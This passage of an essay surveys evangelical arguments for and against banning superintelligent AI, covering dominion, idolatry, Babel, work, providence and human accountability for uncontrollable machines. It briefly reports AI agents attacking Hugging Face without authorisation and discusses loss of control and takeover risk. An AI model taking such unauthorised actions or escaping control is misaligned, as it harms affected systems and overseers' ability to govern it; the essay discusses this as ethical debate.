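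Lennox has used a related point to doubt that superintelligence is possible. In a podcast excerpted by Mind Matters (2021), he said the chance of building one that exceeds people in every direction was "very slim", because human intelligence is conscious and no scientist knows what consciousness is. Like Russell Moore's doubt about machine minds, this gives no reason for a ban and does not rule out a mindless superintelligence.

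If "rank" means authority, a machine that always obeys stays below its makers, and the objection ends once engineers prove they can control it. The argument supports "never" only if "rank" means ability, which control doesn't change. That version is harder to defend, because Christians have traditionally believed that angels surpass people in power without thinking that this insults God or degrades humanity. A defender could reply that God, not people, made the angels, but would then need a biblical reason to think God reserved the making of superior problem-solvers for himself, which neither Ng nor Lennox gives.

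### Handing over dominion

If God entrusted dominion to humans alone, they may not pass it to anyone else. A superintelligence would make better decisions than people about farms, rivers and cities, so people would sooner or later let it decide. Building one would therefore mean giving up the responsibility God gave them.

The signers of Article 1 had already rejected using technology to usurp this dominion in 2019. Ng goes further and counts AI among the things that people must subdue. She wants it in "submission to mankind" and objects to any plan for AI to supersede people.

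The questionable premise is the one about letting the machine decide, because a ruler can rely on someone wiser without giving up his throne. In Genesis 41, Pharaoh finds nobody in Egypt as discerning as Joseph and puts him in charge of the whole country, but Pharaoh remains king and could dismiss him. A superintelligence that always obeyed would be in Joseph's position. It would meet Ng's demand for submission, so the argument would show only that superhuman AI should not be built yet.

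Human dominion would still require more than an off switch. People could keep their legal authority but stop ruling, like the parole board that always follows its software. And if the machine obeyed five directors of one company, only those five would still have dominion. In Genesis God gives the earth to humanity as a whole, so a Christian could reasonably insist that the public, and not only the owners, be able to direct the system.

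This argument shows that superhuman AI should never be built only if people will always stop governing once something else governs better. The doctrine of the Fall gives that prediction some support, since it would lead a Christian to expect laziness as well as pride. But people do sometimes keep a job they could hand over. Many parents still teach their children to cook and drive when somebody else could do it better.

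### Making an idol

Psalm 115 mocks idols made by human hands and warns that those who make them, and everyone who trusts in them, will become like them. Opponents who argue from idolatry apply this warning to a machine that seems to know everything and is available everywhere. They argue that people would give it the trust they owe to God, and that builders who can foresee this share the blame and should not build it.

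In Christian Today's *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI*, Lennox says that some groups already worship AI because it has qualities people normally associate with God. It can appear omniscient because it answers questions, and omnipresent because it is on the internet. *Image and Artifact* describes machines that speak as a special temptation, since the idols of the Old Testament had mouths but could not speak.

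Lennox and the drafters both condemn worshipping AI but do not condemn building it. According to *Image and Artifact*, a machine cannot become a god, but people might treat it as one. The drafters rely on an old Christian distinction between things people should use and God, whom they should enjoy for his own sake. In their view, a tool becomes "a snare" only when people enjoy or fear it as they should enjoy or fear God.

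A critic could answer that the second commandment covers making as well as worship, because it begins by forbidding people to make a carved image. But the Israelites made images at God's command, including a bronze serpent that healed people bitten by snakes (Numbers 21). Centuries later they were burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah was right to break it in pieces (2 Kings 18:4), even though it had been right to make it.

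The serpent is a good comparison for a controllable superintelligence. If a nation began to worship the machine, its operators could shut it down, unless they had begun to worship it too. Nobody could shut down a machine that had escaped control. The argument from idolatry is therefore another reason to insist on control, but it is not a reason to forbid a machine that engineers have proved they can control.

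The idolatry argument is also not specific to superintelligence, because people can put their trust in money, a political leader or today's chatbots. If the likelihood of worship were enough reason to forbid making something, Christians would have to forbid much of what they now use.

### What went wrong at Babel

In Genesis 11 the whole earth has one language. The people settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and begin a city and a tower reaching the heavens so that they can make a name for themselves and not be scattered. God says that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them. He confuses their language and scatters them.

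Many evangelical readers connect the story with AI. The Gospel Coalition mentions two articles that do so, Ng's and one by David Bahnsen in WORLD, before interviewing the computer scientist Mark Sears. Sears makes the same connection and says that building a superintelligence is "an attempt to create our own God". The implications of the comparison depend on what the builders did wrong.

The builders of Babel might have sinned by using a forbidden technique. Daniel Cochrane, who works on technology policy in Washington, places the fault partly in their shared language. In Christ Over All's *The Tower of Babel and the Ideology of AI*, he treats language as a tool and argues that the single language of Babel "extended human potential beyond its proper limits", whatever its speakers intended. He thinks AI brings the danger back, because computer code is universal and machine translation reunites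 the nations.

If Cochrane is right that some technologies are wrong by their structure, superintelligence could be one of them, and proving that it could be controlled would not make it right to build. But the comparison with translation is weak, since people who use translation keep their own languages and remain separate nations. Cochrane also stops well short of saying that superhuman AI should never be built. He notes that God did not destroy technology "lock, stock, and barrel" at Babel, credits common grace for what is good in it, and says he is not calling on Christians to become Luddites.

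The fault of Babel's builders might instead have been their motive. Ng sees both Babel and the pursuit of superintelligence as quests for human supremacy, self-glory and independence from God. Lennox quotes the saying that "behind every skyscraper there's an even greater ego". A writer for Premier Christianity thinks AI developers continue despite the dangers because the work, like the tower, is "intoxicating".

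Motive is a poor basis for a prohibition. Two laboratories could build identical systems, one out of vanity and the other to cure a disease, and only the first would repeat the sin of Babel. Reading Babel as a sin of motive therefore supports neither a permanent ban nor a ban until the system is proven controllable, since that proof would not show why the engineers wanted to build it. The reading is a warning to builders that a law could not enforce.

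The third possibility is that too much power was concentrated in one place. Cochrane also supports this reading, arguing that God scattered the builders to set nations in competition, so that each would limit the evil the others could do. Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer and a fellow at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby, also connects Babel with concentrated power. In The Washington Stand's *The Vatican Enters the AI War* (2026), he takes up Pope Leo's warning against "a new Tower of Babel" and cites the Chinese government's surveillance and the hidden algorithms of Western platforms. Maginnis wants Christians to engage in these debates and does not ask anyone to renounce AI.

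This reading gives the strongest case of the three against superintelligence, because controlling the machine would make the problem worse. A machine that obeyed every order would give whoever commanded it a greater advantage over everyone else than any king ever had. Ng mentions that some scientists imagine superintelligence as a "singleton", a single decision-making power that nothing else could threaten. A Christian who believes that God scattered humanity to prevent such power has reason to oppose ever building a singleton, even one that people could always shut down.

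But the argument holds only if there is just one superintelligence. If several rival countries each had a controlled superintelligence, they might restrain one another, as Cochrane says the scattered nations did. Getting to that point would probably involve a race, which would tempt countries to neglect safety. As Dean Ball warned, a worldwide ban would also concentrate power in whoever enforced it. The story of Babel doesn't show which of these dangers is greater.

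### A world that does not need human work

Before the Fall, God puts the first man in the garden to work it and keep it (Genesis 2:15). Work is therefore part of the good creation and not a punishment, though the Fall made it painful. A superintelligence could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, and with robots perhaps physical work as well. If people then had no work left to do, the builders would have taken away something God meant people to have.

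The evangelical leaders who wrote to President Trump raised this worry without developing it. *Image and Artifact* calls work "a creational good and a divine calling" and says it is unjust to displace people as though their worth depended on "what a machine can do more cheaply".

One reply is that human worth never depended on output, as the ERLC's signers said in Article 7. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* develops the point from a May 2026 contest in which Aimé Gérard, an intern at the robotics company Figure AI, sorted packages for ten hours against one of its humanoid robots. He sorted 12,924, only 192 more than the robot, and finished with blisters. The Theopolis article calls it an error to put humans and machines on the same scale, because anyone who defends human value by pointing to how fast people work must defend it again each time the machine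 improves.

That protects the dignity of a man who loses his job, but it doesn't give him anything to do. The argument was that work is good for people, and a person of infinite worth can still be miserable without it.

A better reply distinguishes work from paid employment, since Adam worked without an employer. People still play chess although computers beat them, and a woman may grow vegetables she could buy for less. If work in Genesis means caring for a place and for other people, people could still do much of it even if a machine did it better. It is less clear whether the work would feel the same if nobody needed it, because a nurse's satisfaction, for example, comes partly from knowing that the patient would suffer without her.

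This argument would still hold if engineers proved they could control a superhuman AI, because employers would want to buy an obedient machine. But it is a weak case for never building one, because a government could limit its use instead, for example by allowing it to search for medicines but keeping it out of schools and nursing homes. Specialised tools may also replace most jobs long before anyone builds a superintelligence, so a Christian who wanted to preserve work would have to oppose many of those tools too.

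### Remaking people and building machines

Transhumanism and the pursuit of superintelligence are different projects, though evangelicals often condemn them together. Transhumanists want to change human beings by altering genes, adding implants or moving a mind into a computer. The builders of a superintelligence want to make something that is not human, and they can do it without altering anyone's body.

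Lennox's interviews show how easily enhancing humans can be confused with building a super-intelligent machine. He told Bible Gateway that both were aspects of artificial general intelligence, but his firmest refusal concerns only enhancing humans. When Reese interviewed him about his book *2084* for Christianity Today, Lennox said that any attempt to make "humans 2.0" would be "a step away from God's design, not a step toward God". He accepts glasses, hearing aids and artificial limbs, which make up for a deficiency, but rejects attempts to improve on what God made. He is especially worried about genetic changes that pass to later generations.

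In the same interview he called a superintelligence that controls the world "sci-fi stuff". He said the issue with technology in general is "not that one resists advance" but that one learns to control it and give it an ethical framework. Anyone who quotes his line about God's design as a verdict on superhuman machines is applying it to a different question.

Lennox's main argument against transhumanism does not apply to machines either. He takes it from C. S. Lewis, who feared in *The Abolition of Man* that people who redesigned humanity would produce an artefact instead of a human being. Lennox adds that the result would be less than human because its design would come partly from people rather than God. But a computer was never human, so building one, however intelligent, does not abolish a human being.

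*Image and Artifact* uses the phrase "a tower of Babel raised in silicon" to describe the hope of gaining immortality or perfection by merging with machines, uploading minds or engineering a "singularity". It calls general intelligence a projection, not a present reality, and declines to predict what engineers will achieve. It does say that "not everything that can be made ought to be made", but it doesn't name superintelligence as something people ought not to make.

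Supporters of transhumanism can also worry about superhuman machines. The Christian Transhumanist Association, which is not an evangelical body, warns in *Super Intelligence* that general AI may be more powerful than people. It proposes building Christian models of character, such as the Good Shepherd, into the system. It sees separate risks in a "hybrid human superintelligence" that joins a brain to a computer. This is the only case where the objections to altering people and to building superhuman minds both apply, since its makers would be doing both.

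### The writers who come closest to "never"

Ng comes closer than any other evangelical writer here to permanent refusal. She objects to making superintelligence the goal of AI, and she does not say that it would be acceptable if it were safe. She wants researchers to choose "augmented intelligence", which helps people think, because it would benefit more people. She does not ask for a ban, perhaps because she suspects that superintelligence may be "unattainable by nature". With 44 patents, she has unusual technical standing for a Christian critic, but she wrote as an individual and not for a church.

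Lennox has grown more worried over the years, and by 2025 he no longer dismissed the subject as science fiction. Asked whether AI scared him, he answered "yes and no", and he cited leading researchers who fear losing control of it. But he was grateful for AI's success in working out the shapes of proteins, and he advised scientifically minded Christians to go into the field so they could "sit at the ethics table". Sears gives similar advice and is acting on it through his latest company, which aims to build 15 AI start-ups in five years.

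Paul Golata's *The Ethics of Superintelligent Design* (2018) is probably the fullest evangelical treatment of the subject. Golata is an engineer who has taught philosophy and ethics part-time at Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary, according to Wevolver's *Paul Golata*. He complains that people have not paused to consider what superintelligence means for theology and ethics. But he describes it as a tool, places it under the lordship of Christ, and sets out to show "how to deal with the existence of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He assumes that someone will build it and asks which morality should govern it.

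Among prominent evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore came closest to saying that superhuman AI should never be built when he used the word "immoral," which he did not explain. The theological journals, or Jacob Shatzer's work on transhumanism, might still contain a full evangelical argument against ever building it.

Christians have also argued the opposite. In the abstract of his lecture *Is Artificial General Intelligence compatible with a Christian worldview?*, Tarassenko (2025) treats general AI and superintelligence as one goal and says he will argue that a Christian viewpoint is "entirely consistent with a commitment to developing AGI". He spoke in a series run by the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, and the abstract does not identify him as an evangelical.

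Ordinary believers may be more willing than these authors to reject AI. In *A Theological Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell Bahnsen of Westmont College, a Christian college in California, writes that the instinct among Christians has become to treat AI as "the embodiment of all evil" and run from it, a reaction he considers all too common in American evangelicalism. This is his impression, which he doesn't support with data, and the people he describes are running from chatbots as well as from superintelligence.

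## The case that no ban is needed

People who want to prohibit superhuman AI, temporarily or permanently, assume that someone could build it and that the result could be disastrous. Some evangelicals doubt this because they think machines cannot have minds. Others trust God to keep humanity safe, or welcome AI for the good it may do, and a few expect it to play a part in the end of the world. Most of them are not responding to a particular proposal for a ban, so their arguments are better read as reasons to think a ban unnecessary than as opposition to one.

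### Machines without minds

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, told Evangelicals Now in September 2026 that the "belief that superintelligence is inevitable is a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". If materialism is true and only matter exists, then the brain is a machine that thinks, and engineers should eventually be able to build a better one. A Christian who believes that people are more than matter can reject materialism, and then has no reason to assume that more computing power will ever produce a mind. He may also suspect that AI researchers expect superintelligence because of a philosophy they have never examined.

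Jay Richards made a similar complaint in Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019), a review of the ERLC's principles. He objected that much of the debate proceeds "as if man is just a machine", and he praised the signers for starting with what a human being is. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, explains the belief psychologically. According to The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026), he said that secularists in Silicon Valley "are filling the God-shaped hole in their heart with AGI" and that religious people are the most sceptical.

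Sankar may be right about his colleagues, but a belief can be true even if people hold it because they want it to be. Christians have long given this answer to Freud, who explained faith in God as the wish for a protective father.

Watts calls it a myth that superintelligence is *inevitable*, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. If superintelligence is not inevitable, people can decide not to build it, and a ban might work. Watts's claim also weakens one of the main arguments against a ban, that America must build superintelligence before China does, because that argument assumes somebody will build it whatever anyone decides.

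Richards doubts that computers can become "conscious moral agents" but makes no claim about how well they might perform. His doubt doesn't show that a ban is unnecessary, because a sceptic would have to argue that a machine without a mind could never outperform people. Mark Tooley, who signed the 2019 principles, told Richards that AI "is strong and will become a stronger factor" in human life, and that human value comes from the divine image and not from capability. These two claims are consistent, because a machine can become more capable without gaining any worth.

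Evangelicals have their own reasons to care about machine minds. In *What must AI do to be saved?*, Russell Moore (2025) recalled an exam he set at Southern Seminary nearly 20 years earlier, about an artificially intelligent cyborg at a church's summer programme who wants to become a Christian. A pastor in that position would need to know whether the cyborg could repent, but a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence would instead need to know what the machine can do and whether anyone can stop it.

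Whether or not AI systems have minds, some did striking things in 2026. The Washington Stand's *The Moment AI Stopped Being a Tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model autonomously found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release to the public. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. Neither system was a superintelligence, since both cases involved one kind of work, but they count heavily against the argument that a machine without a mind cannot do skilled and harmful things by itself.

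A more careful sceptic could say that machines will never have some kinds of knowledge. In *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, the president of the D. L. Moody Center cites Proverbs 1:7, which calls the fear of the Lord the beginning of knowledge, and concludes that Christians will "always have a leg up on any superintelligence". His example is Solomon, who received wisdom because he wanted to honour God. This may well be true, but that kind of wisdom doesn't protect people from a stronger opponent. Daniel, for example, was a captive in Babylon even though he was wiser than anyone there.

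The same belief about machines can also make people more cautious. An article in The Washington Stand warns that an algorithm "carries no moral responsibility" and cannot grieve over a teenager's pain. It cites a RAND survey from late 2025 in which about one in eight American adolescents and young adults were asking chatbots for mental health guidance, and a June 2026 follow-up in which nearly one in five were. A human counsellor who gives bad advice may see the harm and feel ashamed. A very powerful machine calls for more care because it has no conscience, and only what its makers built in can restrain it.

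#### Pulling the plug

Watts also makes the practical argument that superintelligence could completely replace humanity "only by means of robotic machines", which run on electricity, while people lived for millennia without it. This is a better argument than the one about materialism. A machine that killed the people who run the power stations would soon shut itself down unless robots could already do their work, and today's robots are nowhere near able to run a whole economy.

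But a machine doesn't need robots to kill people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed AI-assisted biological weapons in the essay that prompted Watts's comments. Life without electricity would also be more dangerous than Watts suggests. The world had about a billion people in 1800 and now has more than eight billion, most of whom depend on electric pumps, refrigeration and hospitals. People could perhaps defeat a hostile system by cutting the power everywhere, but many would die without it.

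Watts adds that superintelligent robots, having learnt human selfishness from the internet, would probably split into factions and threaten one another with "mutually assured destruction". This is a reason to doubt that machines would rule the world together, but people could still be harmed by their conflicts.

#### Doubt without theology

The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches Watts's conclusion without relying on theology. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create a superintelligent AI. As his title indicates, he still thinks the attempt can cause harm.

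If Newport is right, nobody will get a superintelligence anyway, so a ban would not deprive anyone of one and might prevent some of the damage. Doubting that superintelligence is possible is therefore not enough reason to oppose a ban. A sceptic also has to show that the ban would stop something useful, such as ordinary research that officials could not tell from an attempt at superintelligence. That worry about enforcement is reasonable, but it does not depend on any claim about souls.

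### What providence promises

Evangelicals who believe God governs history have a different reason to think machines will not replace humanity. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister and self-described "AI ethics translator", told Evangelicals Now that even the story of Babel offers hope because it "reminds us of God’s continuing plans for humanity". Southern Baptists have put similar assurances in their statements on AI.

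The Bible gives this confidence fairly specific support. Paul writes of believers "who are alive" when Christ returns (1 Thessalonians 4:15–17), and Jesus says God will cut short a time of terrible suffering so that some people survive (Matthew 24:22). If these passages describe the future, there will be people on earth when Christ returns, so no machine can have driven humanity extinct before then.

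The biblical passages that promise survivors rule out human extinction but very little else, because they don't say how many people will survive. Christians believe God has kept his promises through the Black Death and two world wars, and a machine that killed seven billion people would still leave more than a billion alive. The ERLC's 2019 statement on AI says that nothing people create will supplant humanity as God's image-bearers. That claim concerns humanity's standing, which a machine could leave intact while wrecking most of what people have built.

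A promise from God does not make precautions pointless. In Acts 27, Paul is a prisoner on a ship in a storm, and an angel has told him that everyone aboard will live. When the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose. Everyone survives, as the angel promised, partly because Paul acted. Similarly, a Christian who is certain that God will preserve humanity from superintelligence can believe that God will do it through a law.

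There is also a biblical objection to relying on God for rescue. The devil tempts Jesus to jump from the temple by quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will catch him, and Jesus replies that people must not put God to the test (Matthew 4:5–7). A company that built a machine nobody could stop, trusting God to stop it, would be doing something similar.

In a May 2024 article about chatbots, Russell Moore, then editor in chief of Christianity Today, combined trust in providence with a call to prepare. Borrowing from Psalm 23, he wrote that "we should fear no evil", but he also wrote that "we have to be ready for a very different future" and that he wasn't sure people were.

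#### The nuclear comparison

Evangelicals have already faced a technology that could kill most of humanity. In 2011, the National Association of Evangelicals called for cuts in nuclear arsenals. Its board still believed that God controls history, but did not think this made the cuts unnecessary.

Robert Maginnis, the retired army officer who has compared AI with Babel, suggests in The Christian Post's *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026) that the greatest near-term danger may not be "some science fiction scenario where machines turn against mankind". He worries more that AI will speed up decisions among rival nuclear powers, because "a faster mistake is not necessarily a smaller one". He points to a proposal by American and Chinese security experts for nuclear-style safeguards on military AI, which would protect nuclear command systems from AI interference, keep people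 in charge of serious cyberattacks and set up a hotline for AI crises. Neither government has adopted it.

Maginnis's article plays down the prospect of a machine takeover but still supports strict limits. The safeguards he describes apply to how armies use AI, however, so a laboratory could build a superintelligence without breaking any of them. Nuclear weapons are also easier to manage in one respect, since a warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it. If a superintelligence might not stay where its owners put it, safeguards added after it is built could come too late.

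### Cures, missions and the end times

Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached that "AI wants to be God", does not want America to slow down on AI. Hutchinson, who is 74 and has been preaching for about 50 years, told Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint republished, that he hears greater anxiety about AI than about war or the economy. He hopes AI will find cures for illnesses, but he warned his congregation that people could misuse the power they are creating.

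Other Christians welcome AI because of what it could do for the church. In *AI and the Future Church*, Carey Nieuwhof (2026) calls the AI era perhaps the greatest disruption the church has ever faced and also "its greatest opportunity to reach more people", because he expects people surrounded by artificial things to be hungry for something real. Steele Billings, president of Gloo AI, says of the technology in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* that "we are called to shape it". Gloo AI is part of a company that sells software and AI tools to churches.

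Will Manidis is an AI entrepreneur who describes himself as a Christian. According to Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026), he wrote a widely read essay in January 2026 that blamed the decline of Boston's biotech industry partly on a growing belief there that rapid technological change was dangerous. He wants the industry to explain "why innovation is a moral imperative", and he compares this task to apologetics, the Christian practice of defending the faith by argument.

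These enthusiasts fairly complain that their fellow believers focus on AI's dangers and neglect its benefits. SharperIron's *What Christians Get Wrong About AI* quotes a writer for Acton who finds nothing in Christian commentary about what AI can do well, only warnings that it could kill him and will probably take his job. Someone who has heard only the warnings cannot judge what benefits a ban would prevent.

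Still, most of what they hope for doesn't require superintelligence. The hunger that Nieuwhof describes comes from AI people already use. Even if innovation is a duty, as Manidis thinks, that doesn't oblige people to build every possible invention. Billings's argument supports one condition of the proposed ban, because people can shape a machine only if they can control it. He has a commercial interest in churches using AI, and Nieuwhof was promoting a book.

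#### AI in prophecy

Hutchinson's sermon was about the Book of Revelation. In chapter 13, a ruler called the beast takes power over the world, an image of him is given breath and speaks, and nobody can buy or sell without his mark. Many evangelicals read this as a prediction of events still to come, and Hutchinson told his congregation that AI's surveillance powers would be useful to such a ruler. He expects the rapture, when Christ will take believers out of the world, and the tribulation, a period of suffering for those left behind.

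Online writers make more specific claims. In *3 Reasons AI's Builders Suddenly Sound Like Prophets*, the newsletter writer deadhidden connects the speaking image with chatbots, saying a reader need not think today's software is the beast "to recognize the rehearsal". In *We must hold the line*, another writer, iamawatchman, reports a consensus in his community that AI will help merge the world's religions into one, led by the False Prophet of Revelation.

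Neither writer has stopped using AI or told readers to stop. iamawatchman says it "can be an effective tool" for research and office work, though he objects to pastors using it for sermons. deadhidden sells a manual that includes prompts for making ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini stick to the Bible's wording.

Believers who expect a technology to serve the beast may still see no reason to try to stop it. They reason that if God has revealed that this will happen, no law can prevent it, and that warning people while there is time is more urgent.

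One difficulty is that Christians have not traditionally thought a prophecy excuses the people who fulfil it. Jesus says that his betrayal will happen as Scripture foretold, but adds, "woe to that man" who betrays him (Matthew 26:24). Even if AI is certain to serve the beast, that doesn't make it permissible to build. The prophecy may also not be about AI. Prophecy teachers in the 1980s gave barcodes much the same role, and many evangelicals don't read Revelation as a timetable at all.

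Hutchinson's own concern for people who aren't ready is a reason not to go fast. If superintelligence would bring the tribulation closer, delaying it would give those people longer to repent, which is the reason 2 Peter 3:9 gives for God's delay. A pastor with his beliefs may doubt a ban would work, but he has a strong reason to wish it would.

### Catastrophe without extinction

John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, takes a middle view. He told Evangelicals Now that the risk of human extinction "seems overblown", but that there is "little doubt" increasingly powerful AI agents can cause catastrophic damage to computer and internet-based systems. He thinks the danger is greatest when people with evil intentions use these agents.

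On Wyatt's view, it makes sense to secure hospitals and banks against AI attacks and to keep the most capable systems away from criminals. Those measures would not address everything he fears, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Whether he should also support a ban on superintelligence depends on how much damage would justify one. Bans don't usually require a threat of extinction; many countries ban asbestos, for example. But if the threat is smaller than extinction, the good that a superintelligence might do weighs more heavily against a ban.

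The astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson, of Durham University, sees hype both in companies raising money to build a utopia and in politicians afraid of Armageddon, and he wants people "to tread carefully".

The people Evangelicals Now interviewed agreed that Christians shouldn't simply reject AI, but that doesn't mean they oppose a ban on superintelligence. The newspaper also reports that 70 British MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and seek an international prohibition. Someone could support the bill and still use AI for work such as studying proteins.

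#### Whether the companies mean it

Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, accepts that AI "potentially endangers much". But he told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about AI companies starting to call for caution "just as their investments and proposed share prices look a little shaky". He pointed out that people outside the companies had been asking for caution for years.

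A company about to sell shares has something to gain from telling investors that its product could change the world, and "too powerful to release" is a flattering description. Rules written with its help might also burden smaller competitors. But if, as Merrifield says, independent critics gave the same warning before the companies had shares to sell, the warning can't be only a sales technique.

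Some insiders also had less to gain than their employers. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports that Jacob Coxon gave up a lucrative job at Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human aims and stayed in his job, said Coxon was right. Nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. They could all be wrong, and people who work together often come to share each other's fears, but greed doesn't explain Coxon's resignation.

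### Russell Moore's reply

The title of Russell Moore's (2026) September essay in Christianity Today, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, answers suspicion like Merrifield's. Moore grants the worst that readers may think of the people running AI companies but still thinks their warnings may be true. The summary above the essay says that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are "almost beyond human control" and asks, "Why does no one care?"

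This is a sensible way to treat a witness one dislikes. Bad character is a reason to check someone's story against other evidence, which in this case includes the attack on Hugging Face. A chief executive who boasts that his product will cure cancer also deserves more suspicion than one who says he may not be able to control it, although such an admission can contain a boast too.

Moore had taken the technology seriously for some time. In a February 2026 Christianity Today article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *AI and Faith* (2026), he wrote that what Christians mean by seeking God's will for a career "is about to change dramatically". In 2019 he said he wasn't worried about machines becoming conscious. He could still hold that view, because people can lose control of a system that isn't conscious.

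A person can believe the builders' warnings without trusting the builders. In a newsletter from May 2026 that Crosby (2026) reposted, Moore wrote that Silicon Valley "points out things of which we should rightly be afraid" and then claims that the only alternative is to give "limitless power" to the smart people who can innovate their way out. He wrote that they treat inequality, mass unemployment and psychological harm as harms that come with progress, and think people can work out how to handle them later or ask the machines. He described many of Silicon Valley's leaders as "creepily cold" to anything about humanity that they cannot quantify.

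Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, gave the companies a shorter answer, which The Blaze quotes: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!" The Blaze's writer took this as an alternative to giving worried experts control over everybody else, because the builders would restrain themselves. But a company that stops on its own has no assurance that its rivals will. And if the builders are telling the truth about their machines and are as cold as Moore thinks, there is little reason to rely on their self-restraint, and somebody else has to be able to stop them.

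## Whether human accountability already rules out superintelligence

Southern Baptists insist that people must answer for whatever AI does. The evangelicals behind the 2025 appeals want nobody to build a superintelligence until people can control it. The first position may already imply the second. If nobody can answer for a machine that nobody controls, then Southern Baptists who take accountability seriously have to oppose building one, although no Southern Baptist text calls for such a ban.

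The argument goes like this:

1. People may never cede moral accountability or governing authority to AI.
2. People can answer for a system only if they can understand it, direct it and stop it.
3. Nobody could understand, direct and stop a superintelligence.
4. So nobody may build one.

### Where the premises come from

No known evangelical document contains the whole argument. The ERLC's 2019 statement asserts the first premise in its articles on moral decisions, war and public policy. The 2025 appeals come close to asserting the third. The letter to President Trump warned of machines "that nobody knows how to control", and Walter Kim of machines "we cannot control". Both phrases can mean that people cannot control such machines today, but the argument requires the stronger claim that nobody ever could. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the October statement, made that claim in the press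 release by Hardin, saying superintelligence would "by definition" be a power beyond human understanding and control.

Fry's version makes the premise true but too narrow to be useful. If "superintelligence" means only uncontrollable machines, the term doesn't cover a machine that outperforms everyone and still obeys, and the argument gives no reason to forbid such a machine.

The October signers also assert a version of the conclusion, with two conditions for lifting the ban. No evangelical text seems to defend the second premise. The 2019 signers do ask for control in places, such as Article 5, where they want "continual human oversight and discretion" to deal with bias, according to the text the ERLC reprinted. But they never make responsibility depend on control. Even in war, they hold people fully responsible for what a system does, with no exception for actions nobody could have prevented.

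Article 3 creates a further difficulty, because its signers deny that humans "can or should" cede moral accountability. If nobody *can* cede it, then building a superintelligence doesn't cede it either, and nobody needs a ban to protect it. The argument has a better chance if it starts from governing authority, because in Article 11 the signers say only that people "should never" delegate that authority to AI, which suggests that they could.

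### Answering afterwards and controlling beforehand

The second premise appeals to ordinary fairness, since people don't usually blame someone for what he couldn't help. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* describes such control as a way to affect an outcome "so that humans (e.g. users, designers, developers) can take responsibility". Liu and Xu (2025) define it as a combination of human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Their definition shows what good control includes, but it doesn't show that people are no longer responsible once they lack that understanding.

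Philosophers who think human accountability can disappear speak of a "responsibility gap". When a machine does harm, nobody can blame it, because it is not a moral agent. If the people around it didn't intend the harm and couldn't have foreseen or prevented it, blaming them seems unfair. Machines that learn make this situation more likely. Aguirre (2023) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that AI systems learn to achieve goals without anyone telling them how, which makes them inherently unpredictable.

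*Image and Artifact* is the closest thing to an evangelical reply. It has little authority, since its author introduced it in a blog post, *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), as "a tentative text" and asked readers to correct it. Article VIII of *Image and Artifact* denies that "the autonomy or the opacity of a system" relieves its makers and users of responsibility. They answer to God for consequences they "foresee or ought to foresee". They might still be excused for an entirely unforeseeable accident, but the makers of a superintelligence could hardly claim they had no way to foresee the harm after leading researchers had publicly warned them.

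Exodus 21:28–29 has a similar rule about dangerous animals. If an ox gores someone to death and had never gored before, its owner is not liable. But if people had warned him about the ox and he hadn't penned it in, he must be put to death. His liability depends on what he knew and did before the attack, not on whether he could have held the ox back once it charged.

Wood (2026) reaches much the same view without theology. He imagines a smart thermostat that he can set only in the morning. It senses that he is wearing a thick sweater and cools the office, although he is expecting a colleague whom the cold could make ill. In his view, he still controls the thermostat and is at fault for not thinking ahead. He then applies the point to weapons that nobody can recall after launch. An anti-tank weapon may be unable to tell a tank from a bulldozer, but a commander who knows this can send it out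 at night, far from building sites and farms. The commander is responsible because he set the limits. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh and says people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the weapon's rules, but not necessarily in the loop that fires it.

Wood also warns that some demands for meaningful control are a "ban in disguise". If people had to control every individual attack, armies would have to give up anti-missile systems, which often have to work unsupervised. The second premise carries the same risk, because engineers cannot explain most of what happens inside today's chatbots, and a strict requirement to understand AI would forbid those too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. Anyone who uses the second premise to rule out only superintelligence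 has to say how much understanding is enough.

Wood's defence doesn't cover superintelligence. He requires the user to know a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. A superintelligence would probably fail both tests, but that wouldn't excuse whoever released it. Wood writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is using it in a negligent and criminal way. The shooter is still to blame even though he couldn't steer the bullets.

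So the second premise is false as it stands. People who choose to start a machine can be held accountable for what it does, even if they can't stop it. For a believer, this is true even if the machine wipes out humanity and no human courts remain, because God would still judge its makers.

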